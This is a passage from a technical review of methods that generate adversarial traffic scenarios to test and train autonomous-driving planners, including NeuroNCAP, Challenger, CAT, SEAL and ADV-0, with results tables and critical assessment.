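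The tests also need to be larger. A study needs about 430 independent routes per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the collision rate from 10% to 5% at the usual 5% significance level. KING's Town10 test had 82. Harm to regular driving is even harder to detect because crashes are rarer in regular driving. Detecting a doubling of AIM-BEV's 2.4% collision rate on the longer routes would take more than 900 drives per policy.

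## Generated scenarios for planners that drive from cameras

Most of the policies in the fine-tuning studies received true positions, or lidar data that software could edit within seconds. A planner that drives from cameras needs images, so moving a vehicle in a recorded scene also means producing the images the planner's cameras would have taken. KING could attack TransFuser because CARLA's graphics engine can render any scene. But a planner trained on real footage may fail on a game engine's images for reasons unrelated to traffic.

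Generating realistic images takes a lot of computing. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues estimate that a 5.4-second clip from six cameras takes about 1.4 GPU-hours. Trying about 60 motions in each of 50 scenes would take roughly 4,300 GPU-hours. A gradient search would also need to compute derivatives through the renderer at every step.

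Two kinds of software produce such images. Reconstruction methods, such as neural radiance fields (NeRFs) and 3D Gaussian splatting, build a 3D model of a recorded street and draw it from new viewpoints with the vehicles moved. Generative models produce new video from a map and boxes that mark the vehicles. Reconstructions look most realistic near the path the recording car drove. Generative models can draw any layout but may get details wrong. If either kind distorts the adversary, the resulting crash may reveal nothing about the planner.

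### NeuroNCAP

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) is a closed-loop test modelled on Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. It reconstructs 14 nuScenes recordings with a NeRF, removes the moving road users and puts one vehicle on a collision course with the ego vehicle. This vehicle is stopped in the ego vehicle's lane, drives towards it in that lane, or crosses from the side. If the ego vehicle holds its speed and steering, it crashes after about four seconds. Each scenario runs 100 times with small random changes.

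A run without a collision scores 5. A crash scores

$$4\,\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{v_i}{v_r}\right),$$

where $v_i$ is the impact speed and $v_r$ the impact speed if the car had done nothing. Halving the impact speed therefore earns 2 points.

The table gives collision rates. The correction step shifts a plan away from places the planner predicts other vehicles will occupy. The braking rule drives straight ahead and brakes for any detected object less than two seconds ahead and within 2 m to either side.

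| Driver | Stationary | Frontal | Side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network alone | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 88.6% |
| VAD, network alone | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 92.5% |
| UniAD with correction step | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 68.7% |
| VAD with correction step | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% |
| Braking rule with VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% | 68.7% |

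The braking rule's results are good evidence that planning was at fault in the stationary scenarios, because the rule used the same rendered images and detections as the networks and avoided more than 90% of the crashes. The results provide no such evidence for the other two types, because only steering can avoid the frontal crashes and a crossing vehicle probably enters the rule's narrow corridor too late.

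Ljungbergh and colleagues also compared how well the planners detected objects in real and rendered images of the original drives. UniAD's detection score barely changed (0.490 and 0.489), while VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. In the altered scenes, both planners usually detected the inserted vehicle at 5 to 25 m. The main exception was VAD in side scenarios, which detected only 64% of vehicles at 15 to 25 m, partly because it covers only 15 m to each side.

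The test has no pedestrians, because the renderer can only move rigid objects, and the inserted vehicle never reacts. Later planners score higher. The driving model in *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025), which is built on video generation, scored 2.38 in the frontal scenarios, compared with 1.44 for VAD with the correction step.

### Challenger and the 26-fold increase

*Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates adversarial driving videos from nuScenes. It picks a random vehicle, samples paths for it from a diffusion model, and repeatedly keeps and varies the paths that bring the vehicle close to the ego vehicle without contact. It discards the scene if the human driver's recorded path is no longer safe. A generative model then turns the remaining scenes into video. The search doesn't use a planner, and the test is open-loop.

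Seyam and colleagues cite this work for collision rates that rose "by up to 26×". That figure is for VAD, whose collision rate rose from 0.26% to 7.05%, an increase of 26 times the original rate. Xu and colleagues also re-rendered the ordinary scenes with the same video model, which gives a fairer baseline.

| Planner | Ordinary scenes, real images | Ordinary scenes, generated images | Adversarial scenes | Adversarial rate relative to generated ordinary scenes |
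|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% | 12 times |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% | 19 times |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% | 7 times |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% | 10 times |

Generated images alone raised the collision rates by 10% to 65%, so the traffic accounts for most of the increase. The control is incomplete, though, because it tests the video model only on ordinary layouts. nuScenes contains few examples of a car cutting in at close range, so a model trained on it may render one badly.

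### Searching against a copy of the planner

Seyam and colleagues first examined the crashes of two camera-based planners on NeuroNCAP. In 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's crashes and 95.8% of SparseDrive's, the planner had detected the other vehicle in at least half of the observations between 5 and 35 m. They therefore attacked only the planning stage, not perception.

Their copy of the planner, called a surrogate, needs no images:

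$$\hat{\pi}(b) = f_{\text{head}}\big(A_\theta(b)\big).$$

Here $b$ is the true state of the scene, including vehicles, lanes, the ego vehicle's motion and the route command. $f_{\text{head}}$ is a frozen copy of the planner's planning component. $A_\theta$ is an adapter that translates the true state into the internal features that $f_{\text{head}}$ takes as input. The adapter has 0.83 million parameters, while the full planners have 86 and 92 million.

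To train the adapter, Seyam and colleagues ran the real planner on nuScenes images and recorded its internal features $c$ and its planned path $\tau$. Training minimises

$$\lVert A_\theta(b) - c \rVert^2 + 0.1\,\lVert \hat{\pi}(b) - \tau \rVert^2.$$

The rest of the procedure has four steps:

1. Adjust one vehicle's acceleration and steering by gradient descent, so that it reaches the copy's planned path at the same time as the ego vehicle. A grid sorts the attacks by approach angle and timing to keep them varied, and each scene contributes the attack that comes closest.
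2. Hold the attacker's path fixed and compute an escape path that clears it by at least 4 m after a one-second reaction delay. About 15% of the attacks allow no such escape, and the procedure discards them.
3. Render the remaining scenes, 50 for each planner.
4. Fine-tune only the planning component on these scenes and regular nuScenes data, with the escape path as the correct answer.

The search takes about 30 GPU-hours per planner and the rendering about 70.

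### What 50 scenes achieved

The table gives closed-loop collision rates on NeuroNCAP. Each kind of training data consisted of 50 scenes from the same video model, and each fine-tuned result is an average over three training runs.

| Training data | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery from disturbed ego paths | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
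| Scenes made by Challenger's method | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Scenes generated against the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Scenes generated against this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

This is stronger evidence than the earlier fine-tuning results because the test is closed-loop, uses a different renderer from the training scenes, and compares against equal amounts of alternative data. Every alternative also provided extra training and practice with generated images, so these cannot explain the whole gain.

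Another experiment with DiffusionDrive measured the effect of the attack separately from that of the escape path. When Seyam and colleagues added the same kind of computed escape to the scripted scenes, the collision rate fell from 34.3% to 30.8%. Replacing the scripts with attacks on DiffusionDrive itself lowered it to 19.2%, so the attacks account for most of the gain. Training on scenes generated against SparseDrive also left DiffusionDrive at 30.8%, the same rate as the scripts with computed escapes. But SparseDrive kept more than three quarters of its improvement when it trained on scenes generated against DiffusionDrive. Two planners are too few to tell which result is more typical, and DiffusionDrive's three runs varied considerably (a standard deviation of 4.6 points).

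Most of the improvement was in side scenarios. Frontal scenarios remain the hardest. Judging from the published scores, the fine-tuned SparseDrive still crashes in about 27% to 35% of them.

An always-brake label did nearly as well on the scripted scenes, at 33.1%. NeuroNCAP has no other traffic, so stopping usually avoids a crash and an overcautious planner can do well. Seyam and colleagues tested normal driving only in open loop, where the plans stayed close to the human driver's path, and they did not repeat the search against the fine-tuned planners.

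### How closely the copy matches

On 5,119 ordinary nuScenes samples, the copy's paths differed from SparseDrive's by 0.62 m on average, while SparseDrive's paths differed from the human driver's by 0.61 m. By this measure, repeating the human driver's path would have matched SparseDrive just as well. The corresponding differences for DiffusionDrive were 0.64 m and 0.58 m.

Predicted collisions are a more useful check. When the copy's plan led to a collision, the real planner's plan also did in 60% of cases for SparseDrive and 67% for DiffusionDrive, although fewer than 2% of all samples led to a collision. The copies missed 43% of SparseDrive's collisions and 46% of DiffusionDrive's. Such misses are acceptable in a generator because they only mean that it overlooks some weaknesses.

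Once rendered, the attacks made the original SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of 50 scenes and the original DiffusionDrive in 26. The copy is therefore good enough to find useful training scenes, but not to estimate how often the real planner crashes.

### Three other systems

*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) and *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstruct recorded scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting and train planners on altered versions of them. *Driving in Corner Case* tests planners but does not train them, and it generates its images with flow matching, a relative of diffusion that needs fewer steps.

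| System | How it makes a scene | What it trains | Closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticalScenes | Moves a reconstructed vehicle onto a collision course with the recorded ego path | SparseDrive and UniAD, by imitating computed escapes | NeuroNCAP collisions: SparseDrive 52.7% to 28.2%, UniAD 66.7% to 65.2% |
| World Engine | Finds recorded scenes in which the planner fails, then varies the traffic | Its own camera-based planner, by reinforcement learning | Scenes passed without crashing or leaving the road: 73.7% to 88.9% |
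| Driving in Corner Case | Picks a dangerous path from a traffic forecast after recording the planner's first drive | Nothing | Segments completed once an adversary joins: UniAD 86.7% to 39.8%, VAD 80.6% to 40.8% |

SparseDrive chooses among stored path templates, and Theocharous and colleagues added nine evasive ones to its original 18. The new templates alone raised the collision rate to 57.0%, so the improvement came from training. However, they chose the version from the second of five training passes because closed-loop performance peaked there. If they measured that peak on NeuroNCAP, the 28.2% is somewhat optimistic. In regular driving, the average distance from the human driver's position after three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 m.

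After training, UniAD's open-loop error at three seconds fell from 16.8 to 2.0 m on the generated scenes, but its closed-loop driving barely improved. Theocharous and colleagues suggest this was because UniAD lacked ready-made evasive templates. Training may also have mainly taught UniAD to cope with problems in the converted data. Before training, its error was already 7.2 m after one second, roughly the error of planning to stand still in a car moving at 7 m/s, while SparseDrive's was only 0.6 m in the same scenes.

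The two studies also report different collision rates for SparseDrive before fine-tuning, 52.7% in Theocharous and colleagues' tests and 28.0% in Seyam and colleagues'. Much of the gap lies in the stationary scenarios, where Theocharous and colleagues report crashes in 56.3% of runs and Seyam and colleagues' scores imply at most 6.5%. Different settings could be responsible, since the correction step alone cut UniAD's crash rate in stationary scenarios from 87.8% to 34.8%. Until someone explains the difference, it is safer to compare the improvements within each study than the final collision rates.

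*World Engine* lets its planner practise in the altered scenes. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R - \lambda \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o_t)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid o_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $R$ is the reward for safety, progress and comfort, and the second term penalises departures from the original planner $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The test has 288 recorded scenes in which planners tend to fail, each four seconds long.

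| Data for further training | Open-loop score, hard scenes | Scenes passed in closed loop | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1 | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Ordinary recordings | 49.4 | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Hard recordings | 59.2 | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Simulated driving, traffic not varied | 61.9 | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| Simulated driving, traffic varied | 59.8 | 88.9% | 47.7 |

Hard recordings appear as useful as the full method in open-loop tests, but in closed loop they bring no improvement, while the full method cuts failures from 76 scenes to 32. Hard recordings produced about three quarters of the gain in AdvSim's retraining experiment, but that experiment was open-loop and may overstate their value. Varying the traffic also made the planner drive more slowly than in the fourth row, so caution may explain part of the improvement from that last step.

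Li and colleagues estimate that it would take about 14 times as much ordinary training data to match the closed-loop gain. This is an extrapolation, since their largest training set was only about twice the size of their starting set. Their method finds only failures that occur in the recordings. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead inserts new road users into reconstructed scenes to create situations the recordings lack.

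### Bad planning or bad images

Showing that the planner detected the adversary rules out only the most obvious rendering errors. A planner can detect a car and still misjudge its speed, and distorted images can disrupt the features used for planning without hiding the car. In the surrogate study, the attacks themselves are stronger evidence, because the search that found them used no images and more than half still caused a crash once rendered.

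Theocharous and colleagues report that both planners detected more than 95% of the visible inserted vehicles within 35 m. The researchers had repaired the images with a separate network and rejected scenes in which a detector missed the vehicle, so the high figure is partly a result of selection. Their test on NeuroNCAP is more convincing because it uses a different renderer, where a planner that had only learned the quirks of the training images would gain little.

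*Driving in Corner Case* has the weakest images by this kind of measure. UniAD's average detection precision fell from 37.9 on real images to 18.5 on generated ones. The paper still attributes the crashes to the traffic, arguing that the images look almost real. UniAD's results partly support this, because it completed 86.7% of the segments on generated images when no vehicle was adversarial. But a planner that detects other vehicles poorly is probably easier to attack, so its completion rate under attack doesn't reliably indicate how it would perform with real cameras.

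World Engine trains and tests with the same renderer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that image quality drops when the ego vehicle strays far from the recorded path, as it does in a hard swerve. This affects the comparison between varied and unvaried traffic less, since both versions trained on rendered images.

Rendered vehicles can also have errors subtler than blur. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) criticises pipelines such as World Engine's for replacing a whole reconstructed vehicle with a synthetic one, even the parts that already looked right. It also notes that existing methods do not reproduce signal lights realistically. An adversary that brakes without brake lights gives the planner less warning than a real car would.

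*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) traces another problem with generative models to their training data. Drivers resolve most conflicts before they escalate, so a model trained on ordinary recordings learns what follows a dangerous situation only from cases that ended well. To correct this, the paper adds real accident videos. It also includes a check with real sensor data from staged pedestrian crossings, which avoids the rendering problem but is practical for only a few situations.

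### What developers report about their own systems

Mercedes-Benz employees co-wrote the surrogate study, and employees of the driving-software company Zenseact co-wrote NeuroNCAP. Both studies tested research planners on public data, so neither shows how a commercial system performs.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning inside a learned simulator substantially improved the planner's collision rate, scenario completion and time to collision. Xiaomi measured these improvements in its own closed-loop simulation.

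Huawei's claims are more detailed. Its employees and academic partners applied World Engine to the company's driving system, which had been trained on more than 80,000 hours of recordings. They mixed one million generated clips with five million ordinary ones. In Huawei's own simulator, they report 45.5% fewer collisions in 643 rare cut-in scenarios, 24.1% fewer at intersections, and 15.8% fewer with pedestrians and cyclists. Collisions with moving objects in ordinary scenarios fell by 13.2%, so the company found no sign that regular driving had become worse. These are relative figures, so a 45.5% reduction could mean a fall from 11 collisions to 6 or from 110 to 60.

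Huawei also tested the system on about 200 km of roads in Shanghai. The original version needed one intervention, after it failed to respond to a car cutting in, and the retrained version needed none. This is very weak evidence of improvement, because a system that needs one intervention per 200 km on average would still complete a given 200 km without any about 37% of the time.

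## CAT: new adversarial traffic at every stage of training

A fixed set of generated scenarios, like those used for fine-tuning, becomes less useful as the policy improves. Once the policy can avoid an adversary's fixed path by changing its timing, it learns nothing more from that scenario, even if it never learned to yield. The set also doesn't cover any new weaknesses the policy has developed.

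*CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), short for closed-loop adversarial training, generates new attacks on the current policy throughout training.

### The min-max objective

The idea comes from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), in which Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk, hop or swim while an adversary learned to push them off balance. The adversary's reward was the robot's reward with the sign reversed. Training alternated between the two, with one held fixed while the other learned. Pinto and colleagues warned that a robot could overfit to an adversary that never changes, and that an unreasonably strong adversary could always stop it from doing its task.

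CAT applies the same objective to driving:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\; J(\pi, f).$$

$J$ is the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns in traffic $f$, and $\mathcal{F}$ contains the traffic behaviour close enough to real driving. The inner minimum finds the worst traffic for a given policy, and the outer maximum finds the policy that does best in its worst traffic.

Solving this exactly is rarely practical with neural networks. According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023), this is why the robot training alternated between the two sides. CAT simplifies the problem further by using an adversary that does not learn, unlike the one in ADV-0. CAT's adversary picks from paths proposed by a fixed motion predictor, and its choices change as the policy changes.

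CAT searches for collisions instead of directly minimising the ego vehicle's reward. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two are equivalent if the policy always heads for its destination and a collision ends the drive. In their experiments, however, the ego vehicle loses 1 point for a collision and 10 for leaving the road. Forcing it off the road could therefore reduce its reward more, but CAT does not search for such attacks.

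### How CAT picks a path

Each scenario starts from nine seconds of recorded Waymo traffic. The first second stays as recorded, and a vehicle that Waymo has labelled as relevant to the ego vehicle becomes the adversary. CAT then repeats four steps:

1. A motion predictor called DenseTNT proposes 32 paths for the adversary over the next eight seconds and gives each a likelihood.
2. CAT checks each path for collisions with the last five paths that the policy drove in this scene.
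3. It multiplies the path's likelihood by its collision score and selects the path with the highest product.
4. The adversary replays this path while the policy drives and learns. The policy's new path joins the stored ones.

In symbols, the score of path $i$ is

$$P_i \sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j\, c_{ij},$$

where $P_i$ is its likelihood and $w_j$ is the weight of the ego vehicle's stored path $j$, which depends on how probable the policy's actions were. The term $c_{ij}$ is $0.99^k$ if the two vehicles first touch at step $k$, and zero if they never touch. At ten steps per second, a collision after one second counts 0.90 and one after eight seconds counts 0.45, because the forecast becomes less certain with time.

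Suppose the predictor proposes only three paths:

| Adversary's path | Likelihood | Collision score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Drifts towards the ego vehicle | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Cuts in sharply | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

CAT replays the sharp cut-in, although it is the least likely path. It would choose the drift only if the drift's collision score rose above 0.3. A low likelihood therefore counts against a path but does not exclude it, and CAT chooses even a very rare path if no other path leads to a collision. CAT relies mainly on the predictor not to propose absurd paths.

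### An adversary that does not react

The score assumes that the ego vehicle responds to the adversary but not the reverse. For a given scene, this lets Zhang and colleagues split the probability into three parts:

$$P(Y_{\text{adv}}, Y_{\text{ego}} \mid \text{crash}) \;\propto\; P(Y_{\text{adv}})\; P(Y_{\text{ego}} \mid Y_{\text{adv}})\; P(\text{crash} \mid Y_{\text{ego}}, Y_{\text{adv}}),$$

where $Y$ is a vehicle's future path. The first part comes from the motion predictor, the second from the policy's recent drives, and the third from checking whether the paths collide.

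Real drivers respond to each other. Someone who starts to cut in may pull back when the car behind does not make room, but CAT's adversary continues regardless. Some of the crashes it causes would therefore happen only if a driver ignored the ego vehicle.

In practice, the score does not account for the ego vehicle's response to the new attack either. The five stored paths come from earlier drives against other adversary paths, and CAT compares all 32 candidates with the same five. CAT can correct a wrong guess about that response only when the scene comes up again. With 400 training scenes, nine-second drives and the million training steps used in some later studies, each scene comes up about 28 times, so the oldest stored path could come from a noticeably less capable policy.

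### Attack success and computing time

Zhang and colleagues compared CAT with STRIVE and with a version of M2I that they adapted for attacks. M2I predicts how vehicles respond to each other. The table shows the share of 100 test scenes in which each ego vehicle crashed.

| Traffic | Replayed human path | Intelligent Driver Model | Policy trained by reinforcement learning | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
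| As recorded | 0% | 34% | 14% | – |
| M2I | 47% | 41% | 19% | 0.4 s |
| STRIVE | 85% | 82% | 66% | 153 s |
| CAT, one stored path | 91% | 71% | 62% | 0.7 s |
| CAT, five stored paths | 91% | 86% | 69% | 3.3 s |

CAT with five stored paths caused about as many crashes as STRIVE and was 46 times faster. At these speeds, generating a new scenario for each of 11,000 training drives would take about 10 hours with CAT and nearly 20 days with STRIVE.

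M2I's weak results suggest that a policy in training does not respond as human drivers do, so its own recent drives predict its behavior better. CAT's success against the learned policy may not carry over to other policies, since Nie and colleagues measured a crash rate of only 30.3% when they tested CAT against their own.

### Training against fresh attacks

Zhang and colleagues then trained new policies in MetaDrive on 400 of their 500 Waymo scenes and tested them on the other 100. All the policies were trained with TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and took simulated lidar distances, route directions and the car's own state as input.

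For the adversarial tests, CAT generated new attacks against each finished policy, a check that the fine-tuning studies lacked.

| Training traffic | Crashes, recorded traffic | Route completion, recorded traffic | Crashes, CAT traffic | Route completion, CAT traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% | 63.5% |
| Hand-written attack rules | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
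| Fixed adversarial set | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% | 63.5% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% | 67.6% |

Training with CAT lowered the crash rate by 6.5 percentage points in recorded traffic and by 15.2 points in adversarial traffic. Training on the fixed set achieved about two fifths of each reduction. Training with the hand-written rules resulted in a crash rate close to CAT's, but the policy covered much less of its route, probably because it had become too cautious.

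The gap between CAT and the fixed set reflects more than staleness, because Zhang and colleagues generated the fixed set against the recorded human path rather than the policy being trained. A set generated once against a partly trained policy would be a better comparison. The route completion figures under attack for recorded traffic and the fixed set are identical to two decimal places, including their spread, which suggests a copying error.

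CAT's compatibility with imitation learning is claimed but not demonstrated. The attack needs only the policy's recent paths, but an imitation learner would also need demonstrations of correct driving in every new scenario. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a similar training loop on 500 Waymo scenes and has an expert intervene during training.

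### SEAL: fewer cars leaving the road

Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, object that CAT looks only for collisions and that its adversary often drives straight at the ego vehicle without trying to avoid it. SEAL uses the same 32 candidate paths but ranks them with a network that predicts two scores:

$$f_{\text{coll}} = e^{-d_{\min}/8}, \qquad f_{\text{diff}} = 1 - e^{-D/8}.$$

Here $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance between the vehicles in metres, and $D$ is the ego vehicle's distance from its position in the previous drive, summed over all time steps. SEAL can therefore choose an attack that makes the ego vehicle brake or swerve without hitting it. As printed, though, the second formula is very sensitive to small differences. At ten steps per second, an average difference of 10 cm over eight seconds gives a score of 0.63.

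The adversary follows the chosen path until shortly before the most dangerous moment. A reactive policy then takes over, using short manoeuvres learned from simulated drives that ended in a collision or near miss.

Stoler and colleagues trained their policies with a different reinforcement-learning method and tested them on five sets of scenes. One set came from GOOSE, an earlier attack trained by reinforcement learning, and another contained 100 difficult recorded scenes. Each cell gives the rates of crashing, leaving the road and reaching the destination. Each rate is a separate median over four training runs, so the three may not add up to 100%.

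| Test scenes | Trained on recorded traffic | Trained with CAT | Trained with SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOSE attacks | 37 / 23 / 41% | 27 / 39 / 35% | 27 / 27 / 44% |
| CAT attacks | 46 / 22 / 32% | 32 / 40 / 32% | 32 / 24 / 42% |
| SEAL attacks | 50 / 21 / 33% | 34 / 36 / 31% | 36 / 25 / 38% |
| Recorded traffic | 21 / 28 / 48% | 15 / 36 / 50% | 15 / 27 / 59% |
| Difficult recorded traffic | 38 / 33 / 28% | 38 / 37 / 24% | 29 / 33 / 38% |

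CAT training reduced crashes on four of the five sets but made the policy leave the road more often on all five. It raised the success rate only slightly on ordinary recorded traffic and lowered it on the difficult recorded scenes. A drive that ends off the road cannot end in a collision, so leaving the road more often can lower the crash rate. CAT's original results do not include separate off-road rates.

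SEAL training gave the highest success rate on every set, 3 to 10 percentage points above the best alternative. Its crash rate was about the same as CAT's except on the difficult recorded scenes, so most of its advantage came from staying on the road. The results on the difficult scenes are the best evidence in this comparison that adversarial training can help in unfamiliar traffic, because no generator produced those scenes and the human drivers had got through them safely.

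SEAL's adversaries also behaved more like recorded drivers and hit the ego vehicle at an average of 2.95 m/s, compared with 4.14 m/s for CAT. This fits the view that policies learn more from realistic attacks, but SEAL also changed the attack's objective and let the adversary react, so realism may not be the cause.

### Choosing scenarios the policy can learn from

If every action leads to a crash, all actions earn the same reward, and the policy can't learn which was better. Huang, Xu and colleagues warned in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) that an adversary that purely opposes the policy can make training unstable and the policy overcautious. *From Attacks to Curricula* (June 2026) changes CAT in two ways to make its scenarios more useful for learning.

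It first has a privileged expert drive against the candidate paths. A path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. Further training then shifts the motion predictor towards solvable paths by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{G(\tau_w)}{G_{\text{ref}}(\tau_w)} - \beta \log\frac{G(\tau_l)}{G_{\text{ref}}(\tau_l)}\right).$$

$G$ and $G_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the new and original predictors, respectively, assign to a path. $\tau_w$ is a solvable path, and $\tau_l$ is an unsolvable one. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The loss falls as the solvable path becomes more likely relative to the unsolvable one.

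The number of unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20 out of 15,360 (32 candidates in each of 480 scenes), which raised the solvable share from 96.1% to 99.9%. Unsolvable paths may have been more common among those CAT selects, since these are the most dangerous, but the paper does not give that share. The solvable share may also be too high because the expert, like STRIVE's search for an escape path, knows where the other vehicles will go.

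The other change is to practise difficult scenarios more often. A network predicts the current policy's chance of success, $\hat p$, partly from the policy's actions in 149 standard situations. Training draws each scenario with a probability proportional to $1-\hat p$, so a scenario with a predicted success rate of 20% comes up eight times as often as one predicted at 90%. Without the first change, this rule would draw hopeless scenarios most often.

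The table gives crash rates on 98 test scenes and the number of training steps needed to bring the rate in recorded traffic below 16%.

| Training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Steps to get below 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 18.7% | 40.3% | Not reached |
| CAT | 16.0% | 35.8% | 950,000 |
| Solvable attacks, random order | 14.8% | 33.3% | 693,000 |
| Solvable attacks, chosen by past results | 14.9% | 35.0% | 913,000 |
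| Solvable attacks, chosen by predicted success | 11.8% | 31.4% | 564,000 |

The full method also had the highest route completion, at 79.3% in recorded traffic against 75.7% for CAT, so greater caution probably does not explain its lower crash rate. In recorded traffic, choosing scenarios by predicted success accounts for 3.0 of the 4.2 points gained over CAT. Those 3.0 points are about three scenes out of 98, and results varied by roughly two points between training runs.

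The 40.6% saving in training steps depends heavily on the threshold. CAT finished at 15.95%, so it only just got below 16% near the end of its million steps. The saving also excludes preparation. Testing all 15,360 candidate paths with the expert would take about 1.2 million simulation steps, though a developer could reuse the tuned predictor for later policies.

### Evolved training programmes

CAT selects scenarios by risk, and the learnability method also uses solvability and difficulty. In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead judge a set of scenarios by how well a policy drives after training on it. They trained ten policies on different sets for 25,000 steps each, kept the best combinations of policy and scenarios, varied the scenarios and repeated this for 12 generations. Each new generation starts with what earlier policies have learned, which is why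 the title refers to Lamarck's theory of inherited traits.

They then averaged the best sets into a fixed programme with six stages:

1. dense traffic with short gaps
2. smooth traffic with larger gaps
3. fast, dense traffic
4. sparse traffic on roads with more complicated edges
5. slow traffic with large safety margins
6. smooth, steady traffic

The programme does not progress from easy to hard or become steadily riskier. Ye and colleagues compared it with three alternatives, training five policies with each method for 300,000 steps.

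| Training | Success, Waymo | Collisions, Waymo | Success, nuScenes | Collisions, nuScenes | Off the road, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 79.6% | 18.2% | 65.5% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| Easy to hard | 81.0% | 15.2% | 66.5% | 22.9% | 9.2% |
| CAT | 81.6% | 16.2% | 66.5% | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| Evolved programme | 85.4% | 13.2% | 69.2% | 21.9% | 5.3% |

The evolved programme had the highest success rate on both datasets. On nuScenes it had slightly more collisions than CAT, so its advantage there came from leaving the road less often. On Waymo, CAT reduced collisions by 2.0 points compared with recorded traffic, similar to the 2.7 points in *From Attacks to Curricula* but well below the 6.5 points that Zhang and colleagues reported.

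The comparison favours the evolved programme in two ways. Finding it took three million training steps, ten times as many as each final policy was trained for. The search also used 50 nuScenes scenes, separate from the test scenes, to decide which training sets to keep, so it drew on information about the second dataset that CAT did not use.

The experiments also do not show that the order of the stages matters. Replacing the search with random scenario selection lowered the overall score from 84.0 to 71.8, below the 78.6 for plain recorded traffic. But this comparison uses single runs and changes the scenarios as well as their order. Training several policies on the same six sets in shuffled order would show whether order matters.

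## ADV-0 and self-play: training the traffic together with the driver

CAT picks new attacks throughout training, but only from the paths that a fixed motion predictor proposes. As the driving policy improves, the attacks that still defeat it may become so unusual that the predictor rarely proposes them. ADV-0, the system in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, therefore alternates between training the predictor and training the driving policy. Self-play, the main rival approach, also trains the traffic, but the cars share one policy and none is trained to cause a crash.

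### An adversary that minimises the whole reward

ADV-0's adversary tries to lower the policy's return (its total reward), while CAT's targets only collisions. In the experiments, the policy earns 1 point per metre of progress, a small bonus for speed and 10 points for arriving, and loses 10 points for a collision or leaving the road.

Ignoring the speed bonus, a car on a 50 m route would earn 60 points if it arrived, 30 if it crashed after 40 m, and 20 if it got stuck behind the adversary after 20 m. CAT would choose the crash, while an adversary that minimises the car's return would block the road.

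To keep the traffic plausible, ADV-0 also penalises departures from the original predictor. The ideal adversary is the distribution of paths $G$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim G}\big[J(\pi, Y)\big] + \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\Vert\, G_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $J(\pi,Y)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ when the adversary follows path $Y$, $G_{\text{ref}}$ is the original predictor, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution departs from another. The temperature $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. This sum equals $\tau D_{\text{KL}}(G \Vert G^*)$ plus a constant, with

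$$G^*(Y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, G_{\text{ref}}(Y)\, e^{-J(\pi, Y)/\tau},$$

so it is smallest when $G = G^*$. The number $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal adversary thus takes each path's ordinary likelihood and increases it more the worse the policy does against that path.

| Adversary's path | Prior likelihood | Policy's return | Ideal share, $\tau = 5$ | Ideal share, $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
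| Stays in its lane | 0.6 | 10 | 0.26 | below 0.001 |
| Drifts towards the ego vehicle | 0.3 | 4 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Cuts in sharply | 0.1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

At temperature 5, the moderately dangerous drift is the most common attack. At temperature 1, the adversary almost always cuts in.

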